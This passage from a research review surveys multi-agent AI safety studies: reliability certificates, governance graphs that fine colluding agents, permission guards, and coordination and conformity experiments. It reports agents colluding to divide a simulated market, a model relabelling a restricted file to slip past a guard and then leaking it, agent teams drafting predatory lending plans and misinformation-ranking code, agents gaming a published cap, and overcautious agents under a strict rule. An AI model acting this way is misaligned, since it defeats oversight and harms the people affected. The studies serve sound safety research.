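Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different family of models than the agents they watch. The experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues supports part of this advice, because switching one agent to a different model weakened the link between the two agents' failures in all three arrangements. Choosing a model from another company made no consistent further difference. However, the experiment included only one substitute from the same company and one from another, and the two also differed in ability, so it remains unclear whether the company matters. Even with a model from another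 company, both agents failed on 79% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

### Certifying a group without assuming independence

A company that cannot assume its agents fail independently can still calculate a lower limit on the group's reliability, but it often needs more than each agent's separate success rate. If four agents each succeed on 75% of tasks, each might fail on a different quarter, leaving no task on which all four succeed, so these rates guarantee only a lower limit of zero.

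Bhardwaj and colleagues get a higher limit by also measuring how often agents succeed together. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the agents on the same tasks and count how often each agent, each pair and each group of three succeeds.
2. Put a margin of error around each of these rates, wide enough that all the true rates probably lie within their margins.
3. Find the worst case that fits. Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. A computer assigns a probability to each pattern so that the totals match the measurements and success by all four is as rare as possible.

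The third step solves a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find a lower bound on the chance that all four succeed. The bound holds with 95% confidence, no matter how their failures are related.

In a test with four agents on one model and 717 tasks, the success rates for single agents and pairs gave a floor of 25% for how often all four would succeed. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the floor to 41%. All four succeeded on 53% of the tasks. Engineers who have run the whole system can calculate a floor directly from that count, about 50% in this case, without the linear programme. The method is more useful when they have tested the agents only in smaller groups.

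Calculating reliability by fitting a standard statistical pattern of how failures cluster to the data can give the wrong answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe two groups of three agents in which every agent succeeds 60% of the time and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. All three agents succeed together 39% of the time in one group, but only 33% of the time in the other. The standard pattern predicts 39% for both, because the data on single agents and pairs are identical.

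For the second group, the shortcut is supposed to give a limit below the true reliability 95% of the time. In simulations, it did so 36% of the time with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000. With more data, the estimates clustered more tightly around an incorrect value. The worst-case method gave a valid limit in every simulation.

A second certificate addresses a different problem, which is that people tend to stop testing when the success rate looks good. It requires running the whole system and works like a series of bets. Suppose a company wants evidence that more than 80% of tasks succeed. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each success multiplies the stake by 1.125, and each failure halves it. If the chance of success never exceeds 80%, whatever happened on earlier tasks, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The company can check after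 every task and issue the certificate as soon as the stake reaches 20, for example after 26 successes in a row. This guarantee holds however the agents' failures are related.

The certificate does not lapse if performance later collapses. Bhardwaj and colleagues fed one certified system 340 failures in a row, and it stayed certified, by design. The certificate shows that strong evidence once existed, so a company needs another way to detect a decline.

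Both certificates apply only to the models, arrangement of agents and mix of tasks tested, and upgrading any model voids them. The linear programme also doubles in size with each added agent. With 50 agents there are more than a thousand trillion patterns, far too many for this method, but engineers could certify smaller groups and combine the results into a weaker limit.

For safety, the most serious limitation is probably that the linear programme assumes tasks arrive at random from the same source as the test tasks. An attacker would instead look for tasks on which every agent fails.

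### A theory of agents made of agents

In all of these models, a group can hold capabilities, reach an equilibrium or fail, but only individual agents can have goals. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that this is a serious gap and that safety research lacks a good mathematical theory of *hierarchical agency*, meaning agents composed of other agents. A company, for example, is made of departments, which are made of people, and it can be useful to describe every level as having beliefs and goals.

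Under Kulveit's rough test, a group is an agent if treating it as one helps to predict what it does. When two people play a game in which one wins if their coins match and the other wins if they differ, each player is easy to understand as pursuing a goal, but the pair has no goal that would help predict how the coins will land. A purchasing department that always spends its remaining budget in December is easier to predict as a whole, even if no employee decided that it should.

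Kulveit wants a theory that describes a company and an employee with the same kind of mathematical object. Each level could have its own beliefs and could have goals about another level, as when a company wants loyal staff. Existing theories meet only some of these requirements. Game theory usually puts all the players on one level. Mechanism design, which studies how to write rules for self-interested players, treats the rules and the players as different kinds of thing. Kulveit sees more promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that tries to express both perception and action in terms of beliefs.

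Such a theory could matter for nested governance because supervisors usually watch individuals. If the purchasing department as a whole can pursue a goal that none of its agents has, approving each agent's actions separately might not control the department. A theory might show when that happens and which changes to the agents would change the department's goal. It might also let researchers state precisely what it means for a group to treat its members well, which Kulveit considers one of the most important aims.

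Kulveit compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and diplomats each understood something about conflict but few suspected that one branch of mathematics could cover it all. The comparison is appealing but proves little, because companies, human minds and groups of AI agents may have less in common than wars and card games do, and the proposal does not yet contain a theorem. People held auctions and signed treaties long before game theory existed, so designers of multi-agent systems need not wait for a theory of hierarchical agency. Without one, they have to find out by experiment whether a group pursues a goal that its members do not.

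## Experiments on imposed rules and supervisors

Several research teams have compared groups of AI agents with and without particular rules, supervisors or chains of command. Penalties and well-designed barriers reduced bad behaviour in small trials, but a chain of command alone did little. Researchers have barely tested nested governance, in which supervisors supervise other supervisors.

### Teams with managers but no safety checks

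Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether agents working as a team would catch one another's lapses without any special arrangement. They gave the same 12 jobs to single agents and to organisations of agents running on the same model.

In ten of the jobs, a client asked a consultancy for a business plan. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final proposal. Each of these jobs drew on a US regulator's case against a real company. In one, a bank wanted to earn more from its most profitable borrowers, who were often poor or from minority groups and ran up costs by refinancing and paying late. The other two jobs were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous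 reaction to infection. In both, harmful choices improved business results, because misinformation attracted more readers and leaving patients untreated saved money.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy jobs, ethics meant following principles that Anthropic has published for its models, and AI models scored single agents 2.92 points higher on a seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks, but they still scored 2.27 points higher on the jobs they carried out. Human raters who did not know where the proposals came from also scored single agents higher, giving them an average of 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for organisations.

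Records of the agents' work show how the organisations went wrong. A single agent refused the bank's request and suggested fairer lending, whereas an organisation proposed targeting low-income areas and preparing documents to defend the bank against regulators. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics, and when other agents objected, their colleagues ignored them and stopped emailing them.

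On the news job, one agent wrote documentation that promised to limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked misinformation higher. Misinformation made up 88% of that system's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent's system. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. Anderson cites the study to support treating a group as an agent in its own right, one less aligned than its members. A simpler explanation for the news example is that nobody compared the code with the documentation.

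Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat. The hierarchical ones scored slightly lower than the flat ones on both business and ethics. Their managers were there to organise the work, not to stop harmful proposals, so this is weak evidence about supervisors who have that duty. In some consultancies, the researchers told a share of the agents to ignore ethics. Even a few such agents lowered the ethics score without a matching gain for the business.

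With Claude Opus 4.5, a better model, the gap nearly disappeared on the consultancy and sepsis jobs but stayed the same size on the news job. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, and one of them, GPT-4.1, scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. All of these models are now old, so a company cannot use the results to predict how its own agents would behave, but the results are a reason to test the team as well as the individual agents.

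### A governance graph

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put the rules outside the agents and set penalties for breaking them. The Institutional AI proposal, which *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* left for later testing, treats agents as black boxes that respond to incentives and tries to make compliance their most profitable choice.

The rules are written as a governance graph, which lists the statuses an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. In the experiment, agents ran competing firms in a simulated market, and the rules targeted collusion.

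| Standing | Effect on the firm | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Trades normally | – |
| Warning | Receives a public notice but pays nothing | The warning expires |
| Fined | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of each round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Sustained good conduct, or a credit |
| Credited | Has a short period of rehabilitation | Returns to active |
| Suspended | Produces nothing for a fixed time, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

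A firm earns a credit after two clean rounds in a row and can spend it to lower its fine by one level. Credits are meant to give a penalized firm a reason to change its conduct instead of hiding it.

Enforcement follows the same steps in every round:

1. Before trading starts, the system publishes the graph and the schedule of penalties in a file that stays fixed for the whole run.
2. A program called the Oracle examines public data on output and market shares. It looks for firms that change their output together, keep it unusually similar, dominate a product, or concentrate on one product. If the data cross set thresholds, the Oracle opens a case and attaches the evidence.
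3. The published policy selects a move, such as from a warning to a fine.
4. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph allows the move, carries it out and records it in a permanent log.
5. Each firm receives a notice with its own standing, the other firm's standing and advice on how to recover.

The Oracle and the Controller are ordinary software, not AI models, and neither changes a firm's production plans. The Oracle cannot punish anyone, and the Controller can impose only the penalties in the published file.

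Colluding stops being worthwhile when

*pS* ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected cost of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate an earlier experiment in which two firms can each make two products. The first firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the second firm's costs are reversed. Each product sells for $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it on the market. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it can sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800.

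Dividing the market is therefore worth about $356 a round to each firm. A 35% fine costs a colluding firm $630, so it cancels the gain if the firm expects to be fined in at least 56% of rounds. A 100% fine cancels the gain if the firm expects to be fined in about 20% of rounds. As with bonds, a heavier penalty can make up for weak detection, but it also does more damage when the Oracle flags an innocent firm.

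### The market test

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. Under the first, the agents tried to maximise their firms' profits. Under the second, their instructions also banned them from coordinating or restricting output and from dividing the market, and warned that their decisions might be monitored. The third regime used the Oracle and the Controller in place of the written ban. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two, which made six pairings. Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each pairing.

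Collusion tiers ran from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). They measured how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than they would under independent competition. In the illustration above, complete division of the market would be tier 4.

| | No rules | Written ban | Institutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
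| Runs with strong or severe collusion (tiers 3 and 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with only mild collusion (tier 1) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |

The written ban made no reliable difference. Pairs of Grok-4 Fast colluded less under it, but pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more. Institutional AI reduced collusion in all six pairings. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so using different models did not reduce collusion, though it can help against shared mistakes.

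The penalties seem to have repeatedly curbed collusion after it began, more than they deterred it. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. No run under any regime reached tier 0.

Whether customers would have benefited is less certain. The Oracle penalises specialisation and dominance, and the collusion tiers measure the same two things. A firm could therefore improve its tier by making a few more units of its second product while prices stayed fairly high. Total profit fell by 16%, but the fines may account for some of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

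The notices may also have contributed to the result, because they repeatedly reminded firms to diversify. Running the market with the notices but no fines would show how much the fines added. Even so, Institutional AI has reached the third grade of testing. It has not yet been tested in larger markets or in markets where firms can message each other.

### A guard that reads the wrong record

A fine comes too late to stop an agent from leaking a confidential file. A guard, which is software that checks each action before it takes effect, can prevent the leak. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compares guards with written rules in the first experiments of a research programme called POLIS.

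In the main task, a planning agent at an organisation called Alpha holds a restricted file and needs a specialist. It can use one inside Alpha or a better one at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only after someone approves the transfer or after sensitive content is removed with authorisation. Using Beta's specialist earns 10 points, or 9 if the agent asks for approval first. Using Alpha's specialist earns 10, 8, 5 or 2, depending on how much pressure the experiment puts on the agent.

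The file has a visible label showing whether it may leave Alpha. In some scenarios, an ordinary change, such as relabelling the file, can switch the label to "allowed" even though the original rule still forbids the transfer. A guard that reads only the label then lets the file through. A better guard checks the original permission and any real approval given since.

Abdullah X tested six regimes, each with four models in 96 scenarios, or 384 episodes per regime.

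| Regime | Violations | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
| Guard that reads the label | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

All 22 failures of the label-reading guard came from scenarios with the loophole, and 18 of them involved DeepSeek V3.2. In one of these failures, the model recognised that the current policy blocked the transfer, relabelled the file and then sent it to Beta. Its instructions said that the guard checked the visible policy, but they didn't tell it to look for a loophole. The manufacturer's payment software would have the same flaw if it checked for a "registered supplier" label that purchasing agents could edit.

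There were no violations under either the detailed written rule or the better guard. Agents never attempted a forbidden transfer under the detailed rule. They did in 51 episodes under the better guard, which blocked every attempt. This was almost certain in advance, because the guard checks the same permission that the experiment uses to define a violation. The more informative result is that agents went on to finish the task safely in 44 of those 51 episodes, so a block can stop an unsafe action without wasting the rest of the work.

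The written rule's perfect score is less secure. A run of 384 episodes could miss a small failure rate, and in a separate set of episodes, where Abdullah X worded the same tasks in three ways, agents under the detailed rule broke it 1.7% of the time. The better guard again allowed no violations. Adding the file's original permission to the detailed rule led to seven violations, which suggests that small changes to a prompt can have surprising effects.

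The detailed rule also seems to have made agents too cautious. It required them to use the internal route whenever one was available, even if asking for approval would have earned more. They averaged 6.2 points after deductions for delays and extra steps, compared with 6.8 under the better guard.

In a second POLIS experiment, a published limit became a target for some agents. Four agents each requested part of 100 units of computing power, and the system capped every request at 30. Agents that needed fewer than 30 units asked for exactly 30 in 23 of 512 cases when they could see the cap, and in 2 of 512 when they could not. An instruction to request only what the task needed reduced the number of such requests to zero. A company that tells purchasing agents their spending limit might want to give them a similar instruction.

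All 5,280 POLIS episodes together used about $3 of model time, so other researchers could cheaply repeat the experiments with current models.

### When a written rule is enough

Incentives partly explain why the written ban failed in the market while a detailed written rule worked very well in POLIS. Each firm was instructed to maximise long-run profit, and in the illustration above, a firm that competes instead of dividing the market loses about a fifth of its profit. The planning agent in POLIS could ask for approval and earn 9 points instead of 10. Pressure raised violations among agents that had no rule, from none at the lowest level to 20.8% at the highest. But approval still earned 9 points at the highest level, so an agent could always obey the rule without losing many points.

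Violations were also easier to recognise in POLIS. Sending a file to Beta is a single action, and the detailed rule listed changes that would not make this acceptable and specified what the agent should do instead. Market division develops over many rounds. A firm with lower costs for one product will make more of it even under normal competition, and the ban did not define how much specialisation was too much.

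The experiments also differ in how many agents make decisions. In the POLIS file task, only the planning agent acts, because the episode ends when it hands the work to a suitable specialist. One obedient agent is therefore enough to avoid a violation. In the market, two firms respond to each other, and the collusion tier depends partly on whichever firm specialises more, so a single firm that ignores the ban can give the whole run a high tier. Firms also see up to 30 rounds of history, so they may learn that ignoring the ban has no consequences.

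The clarity of the rules probably explains much of the difference. Within POLIS, where the incentives and the number of agents stayed the same, there were 27 violations under a short rule and none under a detailed one. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the firms a precise limit, such as a maximum share of output for any one product, and seeing whether they obey it without fines. For the manufacturer, the two studies suggest using clear written rules for actions that agents can easily recognise, and adding penalties or guards where agents gain a lot by breaking a rule.

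Both studies test only one layer of rules. Institutional AI separates detection from punishment, but no higher layer checks whether the Oracle opens the right cases or the Controller applies suitable penalties. In POLIS, nothing supervises the guard. The results support penalties and guards as possible parts of a nested system, but they do not show that nesting works.

### Tests with more than one layer

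Kim and colleagues' medical hierarchy comes closer to testing nesting because it has three tiers of AI reviewers. They removed tiers one at a time and also tried putting all the agents in the same tier. The full hierarchy was over 3.2% safer than the single-tier versions, and the version with every agent in the top tier did worst.

In the same comparison, the hierarchy was only slightly better than a single agent that played every role. The gap was wider on the medical triage test, where the hierarchy scored 62.0% and the single agent 55.1%. Some of the benefit attributed to layers may therefore come from considering a case from several professional viewpoints, which one agent can partly do alone.

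The finding that the lowest tier matters most is also somewhat uncertain, because that tier contained three agents and the top tier only one. The larger drop in safety when Kim and colleagues removed the lowest tier could partly reflect the number of agents lost. Their paper also describes the score on this test as a measure of harm, where lower is safer, but treats higher scores as better throughout. The description is probably a mistake, since the other results make sense only if higher is safer.

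Kim and colleagues also ran a small study with clinicians, and the doctors' feedback raised the hierarchy's accuracy on triage cases from 40% to 60%. This is some evidence that a human can correct mistakes that all the AI tiers have missed. However, the hierarchy only judged answers to questions, and Engels and colleagues tested their ladder of overseers one step at a time. Neither experiment measured how many more harmful actions are stopped when a second supervisor is added above the first while agents act.

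### Central and decentralised teams

Whether a central agent limits the spread of mistakes or adds to it also matters for nested governance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as the medical study, compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In centralised teams, one agent assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, agents debated until they reached a consensus. In independent teams, agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without checking them. Teams and single agents had equal computing budgets.

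They report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. Measured by failed tasks, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. For example, independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often.

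Average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks show no general advantage for central control.

| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks with many software tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

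Teams did well on financial analysis because agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. They did badly on the planning task, where each step depends on the one before, because they used much of their budget on messages. The differences on the software task are too small to draw conclusions from, since each combination attempted only 20 problems. None of these tasks tested safety directly, so a centralised team could still be better at stopping harmful actions.

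*From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of central control. It models a mistake as an infection that passes between agents. In the model, a new mistake spreads at first if

*βρ* > *δ*

where *β* is how easily a mistake passes along a connection, *ρ* measures how strongly the team is connected, and *δ* is how readily agents recover from the mistake. In the experiments, mistakes quickly reached most of the team when it was highly connected or relied on a central hub, and built up more slowly in decentralised teams.

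The two studies are compatible if their results depend mainly on how well the central agent checks what it receives. A coordinator that catches a false delivery date can keep it from the rest of the manufacturer's agents, but one that accepts the date may pass it to all of them. A design with a central coordinator therefore needs a check on the coordinator.

Naming a leader may also change very little. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which teams of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual computer and could use a shared forum and code store. One version of the instructions told agents only to form teams and cooperate. Another specified which teams to form, such as programming and play-testing. A third made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from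 it. The choice of instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

The choice of model mattered far more. A team of 80 agents on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the code, but few made it into the game. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

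This is weak evidence against hierarchy. Anthropic's published measurements average across the three sets of instructions, which could hide modest differences between them. They also cover coordination rather than safety. The chief executive could hand out assignments, but Anthropic does not mention any power to reject work or cut off an agent. A supervisor agent for the manufacturer's payments would have that kind of power, so the trial provides little evidence of how well that supervisor would work.

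## Experiments on agents that coordinate by themselves

Groups of agents can also coordinate without a leader. Copies of one model are especially good at agreeing because they tend to give the same answers to the same questions. This similarity becomes a weakness when a task needs different answers or when their shared answer is wrong.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this similarity with 16 models and 301 people. They asked participants to name something, such as a city, colour or month. Some could give any valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. In the results below, each model's partner was a copy of itself.

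| Instruction | Pairs of people who matched | Pairs of copies that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% |

Telling the copies to differ made them match less often, but they still collided about seven times as often as people did. Results varied widely by model. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 collided 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B collided 93% of the time, about as often as they matched when they were trying to.

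Two copies of a model with identical instructions can give different answers only by chance. If each picked a month at random, they would match one time in 12, but if the model always gives its most likely answer, they match every time. Pairing different models, or making each model's output more random, reduced matching under all three instructions. This helped agents that had to differ but hurt agents that had to agree, so no single level of similarity suits every task. For example, the manufacturer's agents should all order bolts in the same unit, but in a shortage they should not all try the same supplier first.

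### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested how large a group of agents can become and still agree. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026. Each group started evenly split between two options named with random letters. Software picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current choice, and asked which option it supported. The agents had no memory, no reason to prefer either option and no instruction to agree.

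After about ten turns per agent, groups of 50 running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo had reached unanimity in every run. Groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. All the models except GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the same curve:

*P* = ½ [1 + tanh(*βm*)]

Here *P* is the chance that an agent picks the first option, and *m* is that option's lead, the share of agents backing it minus the share backing the other. The *majority force*, *β*, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% of the group backs an option, its lead is 0.2. An agent with a majority force of 0.5 picks it 55% of the time, and one with a majority force of 3.5 picks it 80% of the time. Each new supporter widens the lead, which makes the next agent more likely to pick that option.

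A group with a majority force below 1 stays divided. To become unanimous quickly, a group needs a majority force above roughly half the natural logarithm of its size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models the majority force weakened as groups grew, so the largest group that could become unanimous quickly was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

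De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the few hundred people who can hold together in an informal group. The comparison is loose because, as ScienceAlert points out, people coordinate through relationships, institutions and shared goals, whereas these agents only saw a list of choices. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) gives a less social explanation of the limits. It finds that agents recognise a strong majority in a list of any length but get worse at spotting a slight one as the list grows. If that is right, showing agents a running total of the choices might raise the limits. But De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks, so difficulty reading long lists may not fully explain the limits.

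The options were meaningless, so the groups had no bad option to agree on. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) quotes De Marzo's warning that following a majority is an ingredient of coordination but does not show that agents can collaborate on complex tasks.

### Agreeing without negotiating

In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) gave agents a task in which some choices were better than others. The agents controlled two to six simulated robots on a grid, and each robot had to reach a different goal. The agents exchanged their rankings of the goals once. If two robots wanted the same goal, each agent separately named the robot that should have it. If the agents disagreed, they tried once more, and if they still disagreed, the software chose at random.

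Suppose robot 1 is three steps from goal G and five from goal H, while robot 2 is four steps from G and eight from H. Robot 1 is closer to G, but sending it there would leave robot 2 with an eight-step journey to H. If both agents name robot 2 for G, robot 1 goes to H and both robots arrive within five steps.

Copies of Google's two Gemma 4 models agreed at the first attempt in 96.6% and 99.0% of conflicts, compared with 70.7% and 60.6% for copies of two Llama models. Most conflicts involved two robots, and two agents that each named one at random would agree half the time, so the weaker Llama result is not far above chance.

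The test favoured copies of the same model, because Sinishaw and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers as predictable as possible and gave the agents the same description except for which robot was theirs. Copies would therefore agree unless being assigned a different robot changed their answers. A fixed rule such as "the lowest-numbered robot wins" would produce perfect agreement without a model, but the models often agreed on a better choice. All seven models finished sooner on average than the same agents did under the fixed rule, and the Gemma 4 teams took about 13.8 steps, compared with 13.2 for the best possible assignment.

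Agents that usually agreed could still plan poorly. Copies of Qwen2.5-VL reached agreement in 95.9% of their conflicts, but they had more than twice as many conflicts as the Gemma 4 agents because their first rankings were worse.

Agents can also agree by choosing whatever stands out, which game theorists call a *focal point*. If two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match, they often say 1, 50 or 100. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the main comparison, seven models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions when the goal was to match. People did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, because the obvious answer often depended on culture.

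Asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to human level or above. Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote elaborate arguments and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Groups of models from the same family agreed more often than mixed groups, partly because their answers varied less.

### The Ripple Effect Protocol

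Agents that cannot rely on similar answers can share more information instead. Chopra, Sharma and colleagues propose in *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) that each agent send its neighbours both its decision and a *sensitivity*, which describes how that decision would change if conditions changed. For example, a wholesaler's agent might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, or 5 fewer if its supplier's capacity improved.

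The protocol works in rounds:

1. Each agent receives its neighbours' latest decisions and sensitivities.
2. It makes its own decision and writes its own sensitivity.
3. The protocol combines the neighbours' sensitivities, using either a formula or a language model, and adjusts the figures that guide the agent's next decision, such as its target stock.
4. If the whole group needs one answer, such as a meeting time, the protocol takes the median of the agents' proposals.

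Chopra and colleagues compared this protocol with ordinary messaging, in which agents shared their decisions and their reasons. In one test, customer demand suddenly doubled in a simulated supply chain. With ordinary messaging, each firm overreacted to its neighbour's orders, and the swings continued for more than ten rounds. With the protocol, the swings settled in three or four rounds, and total costs were 41.8% lower, at $4,251 instead of $7,300. In another test, up to 20 agents with different budgets and schedules had to agree on a film outing. With the protocol, 70–75% of them reached agreement, compared with at most 35% with ordinary messaging.

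The third test was harder because the agents were competing. Twelve fishing companies shared the same waters, and the protocol let them offer to limit their catch if others did the same. The fish stock lasted two seasons longer than under ordinary messaging, but it still collapsed.

These comparisons barely put the protocol in the third grade of testing, because each configuration had only three to five trials, all on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The design also assumes that agents report their sensitivities honestly, but a purchasing agent in a shortage could exaggerate its future needs to get a larger share.

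Honest reports can also do harm. An offer to catch less fish if others do the same helps save a fishery, but the same kind of offer to hold prices helps form a cartel. The protocol cannot distinguish between them, so someone would have to decide which agents may use it and what they may discuss.

Agents can also learn to work together through rewards. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial market in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. The agents gradually developed specialised roles, and on several tasks groups of weaker agents did better than one stronger model. The tasks included mathematics and chip design, so the results are more about performance than safety.

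### Agents from different developers

In open environments, the manufacturer's agent has to deal with agents that other companies developed. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such agents can coordinate the first time they meet and found frequent failures even in very simple games.

In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by turning a light on or leaving it off, which uses no points, but the players have not agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees them a net score of 5. If Bob is a stranger who is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling earns nothing on average, so removing the wall is the sensible choice.

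Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat". This worked with its own copies, but GPT-5.2 could take the same light to mean "dog". In one failed game, each model's written reasoning described its own reading as the natural or usual one. Agents that wrote programs to play for them had similar trouble. Many ordered the animals and the signals and then paired them up, but they used different orders. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so that a lit light meant a cat, while others treated "off" as zero and paired it with the cat. Sorting the animals alphabetically would also fail between languages, because in German the word for dog comes before the word for cat.

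Telling agents that their partner was an identical copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw. The agents behaved as if their copies would share an obvious convention, but most models had no consistent one. Agents in the robot experiment also knew that the others were copies, but the distances there usually made one answer better, whereas with the light two answers were equally good.

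Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents the same short set of principles, one of which was to avoid any signal that could just as easily mean the opposite. With these principles, players of the cat-and-dog game consistently removed the wall. The principles reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but they also made agents too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention through repeated play. Shared principles like these are a small version of polycentric governance, but agents could follow them perfectly and still cooperate on something harmful.

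### Ten opinions worth little more than one

A company might ask ten agents for a forecast in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, calculated how many independent forecasters such a group is worth:

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

*N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For copies of a small Llama model, *ρ* was about 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. At that correlation, even a million copies would be equivalent to less than 1.5. When ten copies traded in a simulated prediction market, the market's forecasts were correct 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

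Different models had a correlation of about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving copies of the same model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without making them less accurate. The questions tested common misconceptions, which many models pick up from the same sources, so the correlations may be lower on other subjects.

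*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This is evidence that agents from different companies are not fully independent, but the figures probably overstate the problem. Each error is the difference between a forecast and what happened, so an unexpected event tends to give all the models large errors at once. Two forecasters who independently gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors.

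### Groups that settle on the wrong answer

Agents that influence one another can reach a conclusion that each of them would have rejected alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment on majorities with 100 pairs of real opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. They added the model's own leaning, *h*, to the earlier formula:

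*P* = ½ [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

With a majority force of 2 and a leaning of 0.2 towards the first option, for example, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses that option 69% of the time. If 90% of the others favour the second option, the agent chooses the first only 8% of the time. The group then stays stuck with about 94% of agents on the second option, despite their initial leaning towards the first.

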